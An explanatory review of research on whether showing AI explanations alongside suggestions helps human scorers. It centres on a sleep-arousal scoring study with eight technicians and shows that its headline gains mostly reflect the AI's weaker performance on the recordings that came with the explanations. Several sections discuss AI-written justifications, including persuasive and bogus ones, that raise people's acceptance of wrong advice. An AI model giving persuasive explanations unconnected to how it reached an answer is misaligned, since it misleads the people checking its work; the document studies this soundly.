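# Transparent versus opaque AI assistance in human scoring tasks: effects on trust, critical reflection and acceptance

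## What transparent and opaque assistance mean in a scoring task

Sleep clinics count arousals, which are brief shifts toward wakefulness during sleep, to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea. A technician pages through hours of recorded brain waves, breathing and muscle tone and marks where each arousal starts. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can help by shading the stretches where an arousal probably begins. The technician can accept or adjust a stretch, or add an arousal that the software missed. The shading can appear alone or with explanations, such as a confidence value for each suggestion or dots on the parts of the signals that most influenced the prediction. For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) built a system that works both ways and gave it to eight professionals.

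Raters who check facts and reviewers who screen proposals do similar work, and both increasingly have an AI that suggests the score. A *scorer* is whoever assigns the label, mark, count or rating, with or without such help. Assistance is *opaque*, or black-box, when the AI shows only its suggested score. It is *transparent*, or white-box, when the AI also shows reasons, evidence, its confidence or a picture of what influenced the suggestion. Whether scorers do better with transparent assistance, as designers often assume, depends on what "better" means and on which of several quite different displays "transparent" refers to.

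### Many small judgements and a disputable answer key

A scorer makes the same kind of judgement dozens or hundreds of times, following a written rubric. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's rubric defines an arousal as an abrupt change in brain-wave frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of stable sleep. During rapid-eye-movement sleep, chin muscle tone must also rise.

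Experts still disagree a great deal when they score arousals. In *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026) used 50 recordings that ten experienced specialists had each scored independently. One specialist marked 2,737 arousals and another marked 8,679. Nearly four in ten of the places marked as arousals were marked by only one specialist. Scorers agree much more on other judgements about the same kind of recording. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies*, two certified scorers agreed almost perfectly on how often breathing stopped (0.98, where 1 is full agreement) but reached only 0.62 on arousals.

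To measure accuracy, researchers have to treat some set of scores as correct, called the *reference standard*. Three figures describe how well a human scorer's or an AI's marks match it. Precision is the share of the marks that match an event in the standard. On one recording in the sleep study, the AI made 349 matching marks and 107 others, so its precision was 349/456, or 0.77. Recall is the share of the standard's events that were marked. The AI missed 19 events, so its recall was 349/368, or 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A low value for either one lowers F1, which was 0.85 here.

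A model's measured accuracy can depend more on whose marks count as correct than on which model is used. When Pitkänen and colleagues compared one model with each of their ten specialists, its F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. The specialists' median F1 against one another was 0.57. Kraft and colleagues therefore used two standards, a consensus among their participants and the original marks from a clinical dataset. The AI had been trained on those original marks. Measured against them, a technician who accepts more suggestions will tend to look more accurate, but part of the gain may only reflect closer agreement with that dataset's annotators.

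Software can also raise agreement among scorers without making their scores more accurate. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* cites an earlier study in which agreement on sleep stages rose from 0.76 to 0.99 (again with 1 as full agreement) once scorers revised their work with software. This is useful if a clinic wants consistency, but technicians would also agree perfectly if they all accepted the same wrong suggestion.

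### Six things that go by the name of transparency

In the strict sense, a transparent system is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, that a scorer can work through by hand. Such a model is its own explanation. Few of the systems that scorers use in experiments are transparent in this sense.

The feature map is far more common. It highlights the parts of the input that pushed the model toward its answer. It is a *post-hoc explanation*, which means that a separate method or a further prompt produces it after the model has made its prediction. The dots in the sleep system come from a method named DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the real recording with its activity on a neutral reference input and attributes the difference to specific moments in specific signals. The scorer sees the ten most relevant signals over a 60-second window,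 with dots wherever the attribution passes a threshold.

A confidence value shows how strongly the model favors its suggestion, but not why. Cited evidence is a passage or source that scorers can read, so they can check the suggestion against something outside the model. A written rationale is a short argument, usually generated by a language model, that may or may not describe how the model reached its answer.

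Finally, a scorer may see general facts about the system, such as its past accuracy. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) studied the effects of telling users a system's stated accuracy. Such facts can help a scorer decide how much to rely on the system overall, but they are the same for every case, so they cannot show which suggestions are wrong.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the model, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. The sleep system also includes a bar chart that ranks the recorded signals by their overall weight in the AI's predictions. The top three are the belt around the abdomen, the pulse and the belt around the chest. A technician could reasonably find this ranking implausible, because the rubric defines an arousal by brain waves, but cannot tell from the chart whether it is faithful or an artefact of the method. The network may have picked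 up on changes in breathing that go along with arousals. However, Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the reference input, and they warn that this can distort the result for some signals.

The opposite error, a plausible but wrong explanation, is probably more dangerous. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

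In both conditions, the sleep system's suggestions come from the same U-Net, a deep neural network that nobody can follow step by step. The white-box version adds six elements to the screen: the feature map, the bar chart, a running trace of the model's confidence, a line for its decision threshold, a mark at the likeliest starting point and a bar with the confidence for the selected event. "White box" therefore describes the display, and the study compares two displays of one opaque model. This comparison cannot show how scorers would perform with a fully interpretable model. It also cannot show which of the six elements made a difference, because they were all added together.

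### What the studies measure

Researchers judge these displays by several outcomes, and a display can improve one of them while leaving another flat or making it worse.

*Reported trust* is how much scorers say they trust the AI in a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how far their final scores follow its suggestions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that influenced the AI's advice. Among people whose first answer was wrong, highlighting raised the share who switched to correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%. Average trust hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale. Trust can also be low while reliance is high. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026)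 complained of the AI's hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied on it heavily. In a fact-checking task in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust did follow the advice more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

More reliance is good only when the advice is right. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, especially where the scorer would have been right alone, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations slightly raised the share of cases in which people responded correctly to the advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), which an average over all cases would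 not show.

*Perceived usefulness* is the scorer's own view of how much the AI helps. A technician may rate the shading highly because it saves scrolling, even if their marks are no more accurate than usual.

*Ease of validation* is how easy scorers find it to check whether a suggestion is correct. Even when checking is easy, scorers may not do it, for example if they treat the presence of a link as proof. According to research summarized in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when the cited source gives weak support.

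*Critical reflection* means re-examining the AI's suggestion, or one's own score, before settling on a final score. Researchers can sometimes observe it, as when a scorer opens a source or goes back to change a mark, but sometimes they have only the scorer's own account. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire that sorts people's accounts of their own AI use into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. Even sincere accounts can be incomplete. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. A scorer who thinks hard only when they disagree with the AI could still honestly report being reflective.

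*Willingness to adopt* is readiness to use the system in one's own work, which differs from agreeing with a single suggestion. A scorer can accept nearly all the AI's suggestions during a trial and still not want to use it on the ward, perhaps because reading the reasons would make the shift longer.

### Two ratios for reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the final score matches the AI's suggestion. But scorers and AI often agree from the start, and those matches aren't evidence of influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a design from research on human advice, in which the scorer decides alone, sees the suggestion, and then gives a final score. They exclude cases where the first score and the suggestion match, and compute two ratios on the rest.

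- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first scores that the scorer corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first scores that met correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first scores that the scorer kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first scores that met wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a scorer who always told good advice from bad would get 1 on each. Suppose, for example, that in a set of 100 yes-or-no scores, the scorers are right 70 times on their own, the AI is right 80 times, and nobody changes a score the AI agrees with.

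| First score | AI's suggestion | Cases | Correct at the end, opaque | Correct at the end, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 79 |

With opaque assistance, RAIR is 11/22, or 0.50, and RSR is 9/12, or 0.75. With transparent assistance, RAIR rises to 15/22, or 0.68, and RSR falls to 6/12, or 0.50. Accuracy only rises from 78 to 79 because scorers who see the reasons correct four more of their errors but also abandon three more right answers. A hospital that cares most about errors the AI introduces would not consider the two displays equivalent.

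The same table shows that scorers with AI assistance do better than the AI alone only if they correct more of its errors than they add by rejecting its good advice. With opaque assistance, they correct nine errors but add eleven, so they get 78 cases right, two fewer than the AI alone.

Experiments have produced this kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The advice itself can have a similar effect. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 lay people diagnosed fictional patients with help from two models, each correct on half of the cases they saw. One model was trained mostly on dengue cases and suggested dengue far too often. People largely ignored its advice, with a RAIR of 0.12 and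 an RSR of 0.75, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for the balanced model.

Not all studies count this way, which makes their results hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the two ratios, while another ten judged reliance from the final score alone. The second approach counts scorers as over-reliant even if they started out wrong and stayed wrong alongside the AI. In the invented set, over-reliance then occurs in 11 of the 20 cases where opaque assistance gave wrong advice, or 55%. The stricter count includes only scorers who began with the right answer, which gives 3 of 12, or 25%.

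Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions on other grounds. They argue that studies should separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. With opaque assistance, the invented scorers switched to the AI's answer in 14 of 34 disagreements. If they had switched 14 times but only when the AI was right, they would have finished with 84 correct scores instead of 78. They lost those six correct scores because they could not reliably tell good advice from bad, and urging them to trust the AI more or less would not recover them.

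The ratios also require scorers to decide before seeing the AI's suggestions, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to their first answer, which could explain why so few of their participants switched. The design matches one real workflow, the *quality-control pass*, in which the scorer completes the work alone and then revises it with the AI's suggestions. When the shading is on the screen from the start, the technician never records an unaided score, so researchers have to estimate it.

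## Why an explanation could help a scorer or mislead one

Suppose the sleep software shades a stretch of recording as an arousal when none occurred. A technician who sees only the shading has to read the signals from scratch to find the mistake. If the software also shows its reasons, they might lead the technician straight to the flaw, or they might make the mistake look well founded. Researchers have offered three accounts of how explanations affect scorers, and these accounts differ most on cases where the AI is wrong.

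### Checking, and what it costs

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, a person has to decide whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", the person can either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Similarly, a person can verify the answer that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace.

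Highlighting words in a film review usually doesn't show whether an AI has rated the review correctly. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI wrongly rates a review as positive and highlights the praise that influenced its rating. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when given only a suggestion and a confidence value. Because Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, after they had been published, the pattern illustrates their account more than it tests it.

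In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh effort against reward, and check an AI's answer only when the benefit outweighs the effort. They ran five experiments in which 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not measurably in the small and medium ones, where it saved people less work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and did no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. Ease of verification alone doesn't explain this effect, because the bonus didn't make the route any easier to check.

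However, these mazes were an unusually favorable test for explanations, because the AI's route visibly went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A dot on a brain wave does not necessarily reveal an error.

### Reasons that work like a placebo

On the persuasion account, people treat a fluent reason as a sign of competence and so agree with the AI more, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), where 1,626 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Compared with a suggestion and a confidence value, explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change.

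If explanations work by persuasion, even an empty one might be enough. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the favor was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when told "because I have to make copies." That last reason is a *placebic explanation*, which has the form of a justification but contains no information.

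Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested such explanations in a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw placebic explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. Reported trust was also similar for the two kinds of explanation. But the groups were very small, and the placebic text wasn't quite empty. The app promised users that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and some participants cited that promise when explaining their choice.

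A *bogus explanation* has content, but it has nothing to do with how the model works. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw suggestions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. For one group, the researchers had ChatGPT write a justification around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Both groups switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of disagreements, but participants answered first, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, and may have stuck to their answers for that reason. The group with bogus reasons reported somewhat more trust, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

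The content and tone of an explanation also matter more than a pure placebo effect would suggest. In a study of AI-generated reasoning about news headlines, MIT Media Lab researchers found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs less when they were unrelated to the headline. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive justifications that a language model wrote for its predictions. Among 320 participants, neutral explanations raised reliance without improving accuracy, and the extremely persuasive ones did not raise reliance further. Some of these were exaggerated enough to put readers off.

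The three accounts lead to these predictions about what happens when a scorer sees reasons as well as a suggestion:

| Account | Acceptance of correct advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rises if the reasons allow a check | Falls if the reasons allow a check |
| Cost-benefit | Rises if checking is worth the effort | Falls if checking is worth the effort, otherwise stays the same |
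| Persuasion | Rises | Rises |

Vasconcelos and colleagues make predictions only about wrong advice, but the entry for correct advice follows from the same reasoning. Acceptance of correct advice can rise under all three accounts, so an experiment can distinguish them only by measuring acceptance of wrong advice separately, as some experiments in fact-checking and diagnosis do.

### How a better average can hide more over-reliance

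For a yes-or-no score, a short formula connects these acceptance rates to accuracy. Let *p* be the share of the AI's suggestions that are correct, *a* the share of correct suggestions that the scorer accepts, and *b* the share of wrong suggestions that the scorer accepts. Then:

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The first term counts correct suggestions that the scorer accepts, and the second counts wrong suggestions that the scorer rejects. There are only two possible scores, so a scorer who rejects the wrong one gives the right one. If an explanation changes *a* by Δa and *b* by Δb, the change in accuracy is p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δb, so accuracy rises only if p·Δa is greater than (1 − p)·Δb.

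Suppose an explanation is persuasive, and raises *a* from 0.80 to 0.90 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.60. Over 200 scores, the result depends on how good the AI is:

| | AI 75% accurate, no reasons | AI 75% accurate, reasons | AI 60% accurate, no reasons | AI 60% accurate, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 120 of 150 | 135 of 150 | 96 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 48 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
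| Final accuracy | 75% | 77.5% | 72% | 70% |

With the better AI, the explanation raises accuracy by 2.5 points, even though scorers now catch only 40% of the AI's errors instead of 60%. With the weaker AI, the same explanation and the same change in behavior lower accuracy by two points. The break-even AI accuracy is Δb ÷ (Δa + Δb), which here is two thirds. A study that reported only average accuracy with the better AI would show the improvement but not the increase in over-reliance.

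Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a case in which people given an explanation were more accurate overall but caught fewer errors. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered exam problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants also read an argument for the answer, they accepted 74.0% of correct answers instead of 60.4%, and 58.0% of wrong ones instead of 54.2%. Their accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. Each group had only 25 people, so the small rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. Compared with no argument, showing arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of correct answers to 67.7%, lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%, and raised accuracy to 60.4%.

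More over-reliance may sometimes be worth accepting. Fok and Weld point out that someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to defer to an AI that is almost never wrong, even though following any of its rare errors will count as over-reliance. They would judge the scorer's strategy by the results the scorer could have expected, not by how a single case turned out.

But if an explanation convinced scorers of everything, *a* and *b* would both be 1, and accuracy would only equal *p*, the AI's own. Persuasion can therefore look like useful support whenever the AI is much better than the people it advises. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of fake reviews in which people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. A clinic that employs a technician to catch the software's mistakes needs explanations that lower *b*.

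The formula also gives all errors equal weight. In the example with the 75% accurate AI, the explanation does more harm than good if wrongly accepting a suggestion is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

### Plausible reasons that the model never used

A scorer who cannot check a suggestion directly may judge the reason instead. This works only if reasons tend to look worse when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its reasons look sound for 90% of its correct suggestions but only 30% of its wrong ones. A suggestion with a sound-looking reason is then correct with probability 0.675 ÷ (0.675 + 0.075), or 90%, compared with 75% for suggestions overall.

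Now suppose that a separate language model writes the reasons, and that they look sound 90% of the time whether the AI's suggestion is right or wrong. The probability that a suggestion with a sound-looking reason is correct is 0.675 ÷ (0.675 + 0.225), or 75%, the same as before the scorer read the reason. Even a scorer who reads the reason carefully learns nothing from it about whether this suggestion is correct, so any confidence they gain from it is unjustified.

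Readers seem poor at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Participants in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* could not do so reliably, and their trust barely fell when the classification was wrong. None of Spillner and colleagues' participants remarked that some bogus reasons mentioned things the AI had no access to, such as a singer's delivery. Palod and colleagues compared an AI's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produced before its answer, with arguments that a second model wrote afterwards. Participants rated the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Even the trace may not faithfully reflect the computation behind an answer.

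Even a faithful explanation can mislead a scorer. The highlights in the film review could accurately show what misled the model, and a reader could still find them convincing. A faithful explanation can also reveal bad reasoning behind a correct suggestion and tempt the scorer to reject it. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps someone check the answer. For example, a passage that gives Einstein's birthplace is good evidence even if the model never used it. An unfaithful explanation is therefore most dangerous when the scorer has nothing else to check.

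### Where the formula stops working

Many scores are not yes-or-no. With more than two options, a scorer can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer, so the second term needs another factor, *c*, the chance of being right after rejecting wrong advice:

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)·c

Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always let both tell whether it is right, so they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Detecting an error is less useful to someone who can't then supply the right answer.

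The formula fits arousal marking even less well, because a scorer can adjust a suggestion rather than fully accept or reject it, and the software offers no suggestion for an arousal it misses.

The formula also holds *a* and *b* fixed, but real scorers tire, learn and grow used to the software. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to assign occupations to 50 short biographies with an AI's help. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from about 47% to 60%, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Among those who worked in shorter sessions, over-reliance fell slightly for people without explanations but rose for people with them. The groups were small, so that contrast is tentative. Still, acceptance rates from a brief experiment may be too optimistic for a technician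 several hours into scoring a night's recording.

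## An experiment with professional sleep scorers

According to reviews that Kraft and colleagues cite, only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations test them on real users doing their real work. The sleep study is among that 5%. Its eight participants all had at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. Most worked for companies that score recordings for hospitals and sleep laboratories. Each received 300 euros for about five and a half hours of remote work, which a moderator followed on a shared screen. Many other experts declined because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to give away their expertise. The eight who accepted may therefore view AI more favorably than sleep technicians in general.

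### Four conditions, four recordings

Each technician worked under four conditions. The AI's suggestions came with or without the transparency elements, and they appeared either from the start or only in a quality-control pass. Kraft and colleagues randomized the order of the conditions for each technician. In every condition, the technicians scored from the beginning of the night until 1 a.m., about three hours of sleep per recording.

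All eight technicians worked under all four conditions, so differences in how generously they score affect each condition equally. But each condition had its own recording, which was the same for every technician. For example, they all did the transparent quality-control pass on one patient's recording and the opaque pass on another's. A difference between two conditions could therefore come from the display or from the patient.

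Kraft and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing recordings on which the AI performed about equally well. They ranked 14 test recordings by F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. They used the top recording to train the participants and the next three in the experiment. For the fourth experimental recording, they skipped two that had too many false alarms and took the next one on the list. Over the whole night, the AI's F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 on these four recordings and from 0.52 to 0.71 on the nine they left out, so the technicians worked with recordings on which the AI did better than on most.

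### The detector and what it showed

The AI is a smaller version of DeepSleep, a network that won a 2018 competition in arousal detection. For each moment of the recording, it outputs its confidence that an arousal is starting. The software smooths these values over three seconds and shades the stretches where they exceed a threshold. It merges stretches that are within ten seconds of each other and discards any that last over a minute. *ALPEC* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians usually mark only where an arousal begins. The accuracy figures therefore compare only the starting points.

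Kraft and colleagues chose a low threshold, 0.11, to maximize F2 on the training data. They reasoned that a technician can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice an arousal that the software missed. The low threshold produces many suggestions that are often wrong, so the system relies on technicians to reject many of them. Rejecting one takes no effort, because a suggestion enters the final score only if someone accepts it.

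In the transparent version, technicians could open the map of dots for each suggestion at three levels of detail. The map explains only the moment at which an arousal most likely began, and it shows only the data that raised the model's confidence, so a technician who suspects a false alarm cannot see what counted against the suggestion. The confidence trace runs through the whole recording next to a line marking the threshold. It shows how far the model's confidence rose above the threshold for each suggestion, and also where it fell just short. The trace is the only element that helps a technician find arousals the software missed.

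Kraft and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, another method for attributing a prediction to parts of the input, on one randomly chosen arousal. The two methods agreed closely on how much each signal mattered overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but for most signals they agreed only weakly on *when* it mattered. Agreement on timing was lowest for the pulse, which ranked second in the bar chart that the technicians saw. The dots on the pulse trace may therefore have reflected DeepLIFT more than the detector. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single event, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

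### Two answer keys

The study's main reference standard is the set of clinical marks used to train the AI. About five professionals made these marks during the clinic's ordinary work, with one person scoring each recording. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Polysomnography (CPS) Dataset*, state that these experts came from the company NRI Medizintechnik and started from the suggestions of an older program, DOMINO, so the standard for each recording is one expert's revision of a program's output. NRI also employs some of the experiment's participants, who may share the company's scoring habits.

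The consensus standard covers only the two quality-control recordings, because only there did the technicians first score without help. Kraft and colleagues pooled the unaided marks of all eight with the clinical marks, grouped marks that lay within about ten seconds of each other, and set aside those that only one person had made. They then estimated how likely each group was to be a real arousal, giving more weight to more reliable scorers. Each scorer has a sensitivity *s*, the chance of marking a real arousal, and a specificity *q*, the chance of leaving a false one unmarked. The odds that a group of marks is a real arousal are then:

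odds = prior odds × (product of s ÷ (1 − q) over scorers who marked it) × (product of (1 − s) ÷ q over scorers who did not)

For example, if a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, their mark doubles the odds, and a missing mark divides them by three. If another scorer marks 80% of real arousals but also 80% of false ones, their marks leave the odds unchanged. Nobody knows these reliabilities in advance, so the algorithm starts with a guess, calculates the odds, uses them to update the reliabilities, and repeats until the values stop changing. It keeps every group with a probability of at least one half.

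This left 76 arousals in the consensus, fewer than half of the 160 in the clinical standard for the same hours. The AI suggested 210. The technicians varied just as widely before they had any help, marking between 48 and 212 arousals.

Given a list of possible arousals, the eight technicians agreed on which were real only slightly more than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11. It was low partly because the calculation covers only places that at least two people marked, and leaves out the long quiet stretches on which everyone agreed. Pitkänen and colleagues found a median of 0.46 on a similar scale, but the two figures are not comparable because they compared their ten specialists second by second, including the quiet seconds.

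### The same marks, scored twice

The table gives average results for the two quality-control recordings, with the transparent and opaque displays combined. The unaided figures for the consensus also include the clinical annotator.

| | Consensus: precision | Consensus: recall | Consensus: F1 | Clinical: precision | Clinical: recall | Clinical: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians alone | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
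| Technicians with AI | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

AI help did not improve the technicians' scoring when measured against the consensus. They found more of the arousals but also marked more false ones, and the average change in F1 was 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.030 to 0.037). When measured against the clinical standard, all eight technicians improved, and their average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Their F1 scores also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 0.09 to 0.05. But all eight still scored lower than the AI alone.

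Both comparisons use the same marks. The eight technicians made a total of 858 marks without AI help and 1,232 after seeing the AI's suggestions, an increase of 374. Correct marks account for 239 (64%) of that increase when judged against the clinical standard, but only 101 (27%) when judged against the consensus. The clinical annotators had marked arousals generously, and Kraft and colleagues interpret the gain as alignment with that particular standard.

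That could be what a sleep laboratory wants if it has a house standard it trusts and staff who depart from it in different directions. It is weaker evidence that the technicians became better at recognizing arousals. The consensus is also biased, though, in favor of unaided scoring, because the technicians' unaided marks helped to define it. The lack of any gain against the consensus could therefore hide a small real improvement.

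The totals also allow a rough estimate of how well the technicians sorted good suggestions from bad. Working alone, they missed a total of 201 consensus arousals, counting each arousal once for every person who missed it. With help they recovered about half. The AI also made between about 660 and 1,100 false suggestions at places they had not already marked, depending on how many of their own false marks overlapped with the AI's. Their false marks rose by 273, so if nearly all of these were accepted suggestions, they accepted between a quarter and two fifths of the false ones. In the earlier formula, *a* was therefore about 0.5 and *b* about 0.25 to 0.4. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the technicians could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Judging by these figures, they seem to have had some ability to do so, but not enough to make up for how many of the suggestions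 were false.

### Many additions and few deletions

Technicians used the quality-control pass almost entirely to add marks. Half of them deleted nothing with the transparent display, and only one deleted anything with the opaque display. Technicians generally added more marks with the transparent display than with the opaque one.

Kraft and colleagues take this to mean that transparent suggestions influence scorers more, and that opaque help further weakens scorers' already slight tendency to question their own marks. Deleting a mark is one of the few visible signs of critical reflection in this task. But the two displays were used with different recordings. Technicians have more to add on a recording with more suggestions or more arousals that people tend to miss, and more to delete on one where they made more doubtful marks in the first pass.

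The interface also makes additions more likely than deletions. Shading draws attention to places the technician has not marked, but the only sign that the AI does not support an existing mark is the absence of shading around it. Deletions also don't capture all reflection, because the data do not show when a technician reconsiders a mark and decides to keep it.

### Where the 18% and the 30% come from

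In their abstract, Kraft and colleagues report that transparent help improved event-level performance in quality control by about 30% over opaque help. Averaged over both timings, the improvement was 18%. Both figures refer to a ratio, the F1 of a technician working with the AI (the "team") divided by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. Most readers would wrongly take them to mean that the technicians' marks were 30% or 18% more accurate. All the scores behind the ratio use the clinical standard.

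| Condition | Team F1 | AI's own F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Quality control, opaque | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, opaque | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The AI did worse on both of the recordings that came with the transparent display. The recordings had looked well matched over the whole night, but the technicians scored only the first part of it, and there the AI's F1 was about 0.65 on one pair and 0.75 on the other. A ratio goes up when its numerator rises or when its denominator falls, and here both happened. The two contributions are easy to separate:

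transparent ratio ÷ opaque ratio = (transparent team F1 ÷ opaque team F1) × (opaque AI F1 ÷ transparent AI F1)

| | Change in team F1 | Effect of the weaker AI | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | × 1.13 | × 1.14 | × 1.29 |
| From the start | × 0.93 | × 1.16 | × 1.08 |
| Both timings (geometric mean) | × 1.03 | × 1.15 | × 1.18 |

(The published 30% for quality control differs from the 29% here because of rounding.)

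Over both timings, technicians' F1 was only about 3% higher with the transparent display. Most of the 18% comes from the AI's weaker performance on those recordings. In quality control, about half of the gain comes from the technicians and half from the AI's weaker performance. When help was available from the start, teams with the transparent display had an F1 about 7% lower than teams with the opaque one, even though their ratio was higher.

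The same step gives confidence intervals for team F1 itself. The AI's F1 is fixed for each recording, so dividing by it changes all eight technicians' results by the same factor, and the published intervals can be divided by that factor too. The overall gain, published as 18% with an interval from 9% to 27%, becomes 3% with an interval from about −5% to 11%, which is compatible with no effect. The gain in quality control remains, at about 14% with an interval from 6% to 23%. But these intervals reflect only the differences between technicians, not those between patients. Each condition used one patient, and a 14% difference between two patients would not be surprising.

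### The case for dividing by the AI's score

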